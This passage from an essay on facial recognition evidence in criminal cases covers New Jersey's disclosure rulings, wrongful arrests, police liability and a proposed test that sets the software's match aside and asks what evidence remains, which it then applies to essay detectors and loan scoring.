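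New Jersey's courts have done the most to change this. In *State v. Arteaga* (2023), witnesses to a robbery had picked Francisco Arteaga from photographs after a New York police search had returned him as a possible match. An appeal court ordered prosecutors to give his lawyers details of the search, including the software's error rates, so that they could test the identification's reliability. The court relied on the constitutional rule that prosecutors must disclose evidence that may help the defendant.

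The state's Supreme Court largely confirmed this in June 2026, in the case of Tybear Miles, whom prosecutors had charged with murder. According to Reason's *New Jersey Supreme Court Requires Transparency for Facial Recognition Evidence* (2026), prosecutors must name the software and its maker, disclose public information about its error rates and hand over the original photograph. Biometric Update's *Judge orders disclosure of Clearview AI role in DC facial recognition arrest* adds that the unanimous ruling covers edited versions of that photograph and the other candidates the search returned. The ruling doesn't require prosecutors to disclose the source code, though a defendant can ask for it if he shows a good reason.

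Miles's case shows why the list of candidates matters more than the code. One search ranked him eighth out of ten, while another put five different photographs of him in the first five places. A lawyer who saw only the second result would think the match much stronger than a lawyer who saw both.

### When breaking the rule has a cost

More warnings would probably have made no difference to the officers in these cases, who ignored the ones they had. Florence's police had a written policy against relying on a face match alone, and Cleveland's detective had a disclaimer. Orlando's police policy said that a face recognition result was only a lead and not probable cause, but officers there still used one, with a line-up, in the case against Beau Burgess, whose time card showed he was at work 70 miles away. In Reno, Nevada, an officer arrested Jason Killinger after a casino's software flagged him.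 The officer later testified that the match needed corroboration and had none, according to the complaint quoted in Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police*.

Excluding evidence gives police a stronger reason to obey, because a detective who hides a face match may lose a murder case. But it directly helps only people who had incriminating evidence found in a search. Osorio had nothing to exclude, and his 15 days in jail were already over. He benefits from the rule only if it makes the next detective more careful. The drawback is that a jury may never see a gun that could prove who killed Blake Story.

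Liability can help people like Osorio, and it changes the calculation that made checking flags unprofitable. Suppose it costs a police department $200 in staff time to check a match properly, and one in 20 of the people it would otherwise arrest is innocent. A successful lawsuit costs it $200,000, which is what a Louisiana sheriff's office paid Randal Reid, according to Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest in US linked to facial recognition error*. If a share w of the innocent people win such a sum, each check saves the department on average:

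0.05 × w × $200,000 = $10,000w

Checking benefits the department only if w is above 2%. If police can keep a match secret, few victims will learn enough to sue, and w may well stay below that level. In Reid's case, the detective told the judge that "a credible source" had identified Reid, and didn't mention Clearview. Disclosing matches therefore makes liability more effective and also helps defendants at trial.

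Lawsuits are also difficult to win. White reports in *Woman wrongly accused of carjacking loses lawsuit against Detroit police* that a judge dismissed Porcha Woodruff's lawsuit against a Detroit officer in August 2025. The carjacking victim had picked Woodruff from a line-up, and the judge said Woodruff's lawyer hadn't shown that the officer lacked probable cause. Kessler and colleagues point out that the judge also wrote in her decision that face searches "may be fundamentally unreliable". Detroit's current rules would not let police seek a warrant on the evidence in this case, so they give people more protection than the Constitution does, at least as this judge read it.

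Even when the victim wins, the officer seldom pays. Joanna Schwartz found in *Police Indemnification* (2014) that governments paid 99.98% of the money plaintiffs recovered in the police civil rights cases she studied. Liability therefore works mainly by giving cities a reason to train and supervise their officers. But a city isn't automatically liable for an officer's mistake. Killinger's lawyers have asked a judge to hold Reno liable, arguing that it failed to train its police, according to Biometric Update's *Reno PD liability in facial recognition arrest lawsuit comes down to training*.

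Nobody has measured whether such penalties reduce wrongful arrests. Detroit has too few known cases to show an effect. The ACLU's list of April 2026 has three arrests there between 2019 and early 2023 and none after the settlement. Three arrests in the five and a half years before the settlement is about one every two years, so even if nothing had changed, the chance of seeing none by April 2026 would have been better than one in three. A more useful test would compare the files behind Detroit's warrants before and after the settlement and count how many contained independent evidence.

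### Taking the flag out of the file

Eurasia Review proposes a test in which a supervisor or judge could set aside the software's suggestion in any such file and ask what reliable evidence still connects the person to the offence. The second step of *Franks* is similar, but it applies only after a defendant has shown that an officer was dishonest or reckless. The removal test would also apply to an honest officer who disclosed everything but had too little evidence.

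Evidence fails the test if it exists only because of the flag. That rules out both the match and the line-up in Woodruff's case, and it leaves no evidence in Osorio's. An alibi is still worth checking, but an innocent person shouldn't have to produce one before the police have any evidence against them.

The Cleveland case is harder. Without the match, police still had footage of the killer running towards a particular building, and of a man who looked and walked like him leaving it six days later. That might justify searching the building's apartments even if nobody knew the man's name. But Tolbert's lawyers say cameras showed the suspect going in and out of a different building on the night of the murder. The match adds less than it seems to, because the software searched for the man in the shop. Even a correct match would show only that Tolbert was that man, and police would still have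 to link him to the killer by his clothes and the way he walked.

Some evidence against Miles would also remain without the match, but it shows only who he is and roughly where he was, not that he shot anybody. An informant had recognised him in security footage and given police his Instagram name, and his sister and a former girlfriend also identified him. But the footage that they and other witnesses saw was recorded before the murder, with the latest of it from seven minutes earlier, and no witness identified him as the gunman.

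The remaining evidence also has to be specific. Suppose a search returns ten innocent lookalikes, and detectives check each one for another connection to the crime, such as living nearby, that one in 20 innocent people would have by chance. The probability that at least one of the ten has it is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. A detective who finds such a connection should tell the judge how many people he checked.

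The test discards some information that a flag contains. Suppose the other evidence makes it even odds that a man is guilty, and a good match makes it 95% likely. Under the test, police must proceed as if the odds were still even. They can keep investigating, but some guilty people will stay free for longer. That seems worth accepting for arrests, since detectives are bad at judging how much a match adds, and a correct flag often leads to better evidence. English criminal courts start from nearly the opposite position by presuming that a computer was working properly.

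The test is easy to meet for a live alert, because an officer can check the passer-by's identity. It is often impossible to meet for a flagged essay, because without the detector's score a university may have only a tutor's suspicion. The test would therefore clear most of the 95 honest students and most of the 450 cheats, except those whose essays contained something like invented references. A university that thinks this too lenient is willing to punish students on the strength of the detector's score.

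A bank deciding on a loan is predicting whether the applicant will repay, not accusing her of anything she has done, so the removal test doesn't work. If the bank sets the score aside, it has to make another prediction from much the same records. The rights in Article 22 are more useful to her, provided she can see the records, correct them, and reach somebody able to change the decision. Some platform decisions are accusations, such as closing an account for child exploitation, but hiding a post as probable spam hardly is. The Digital Services Act already forbids platforms from deciding complaints by automated means alone.
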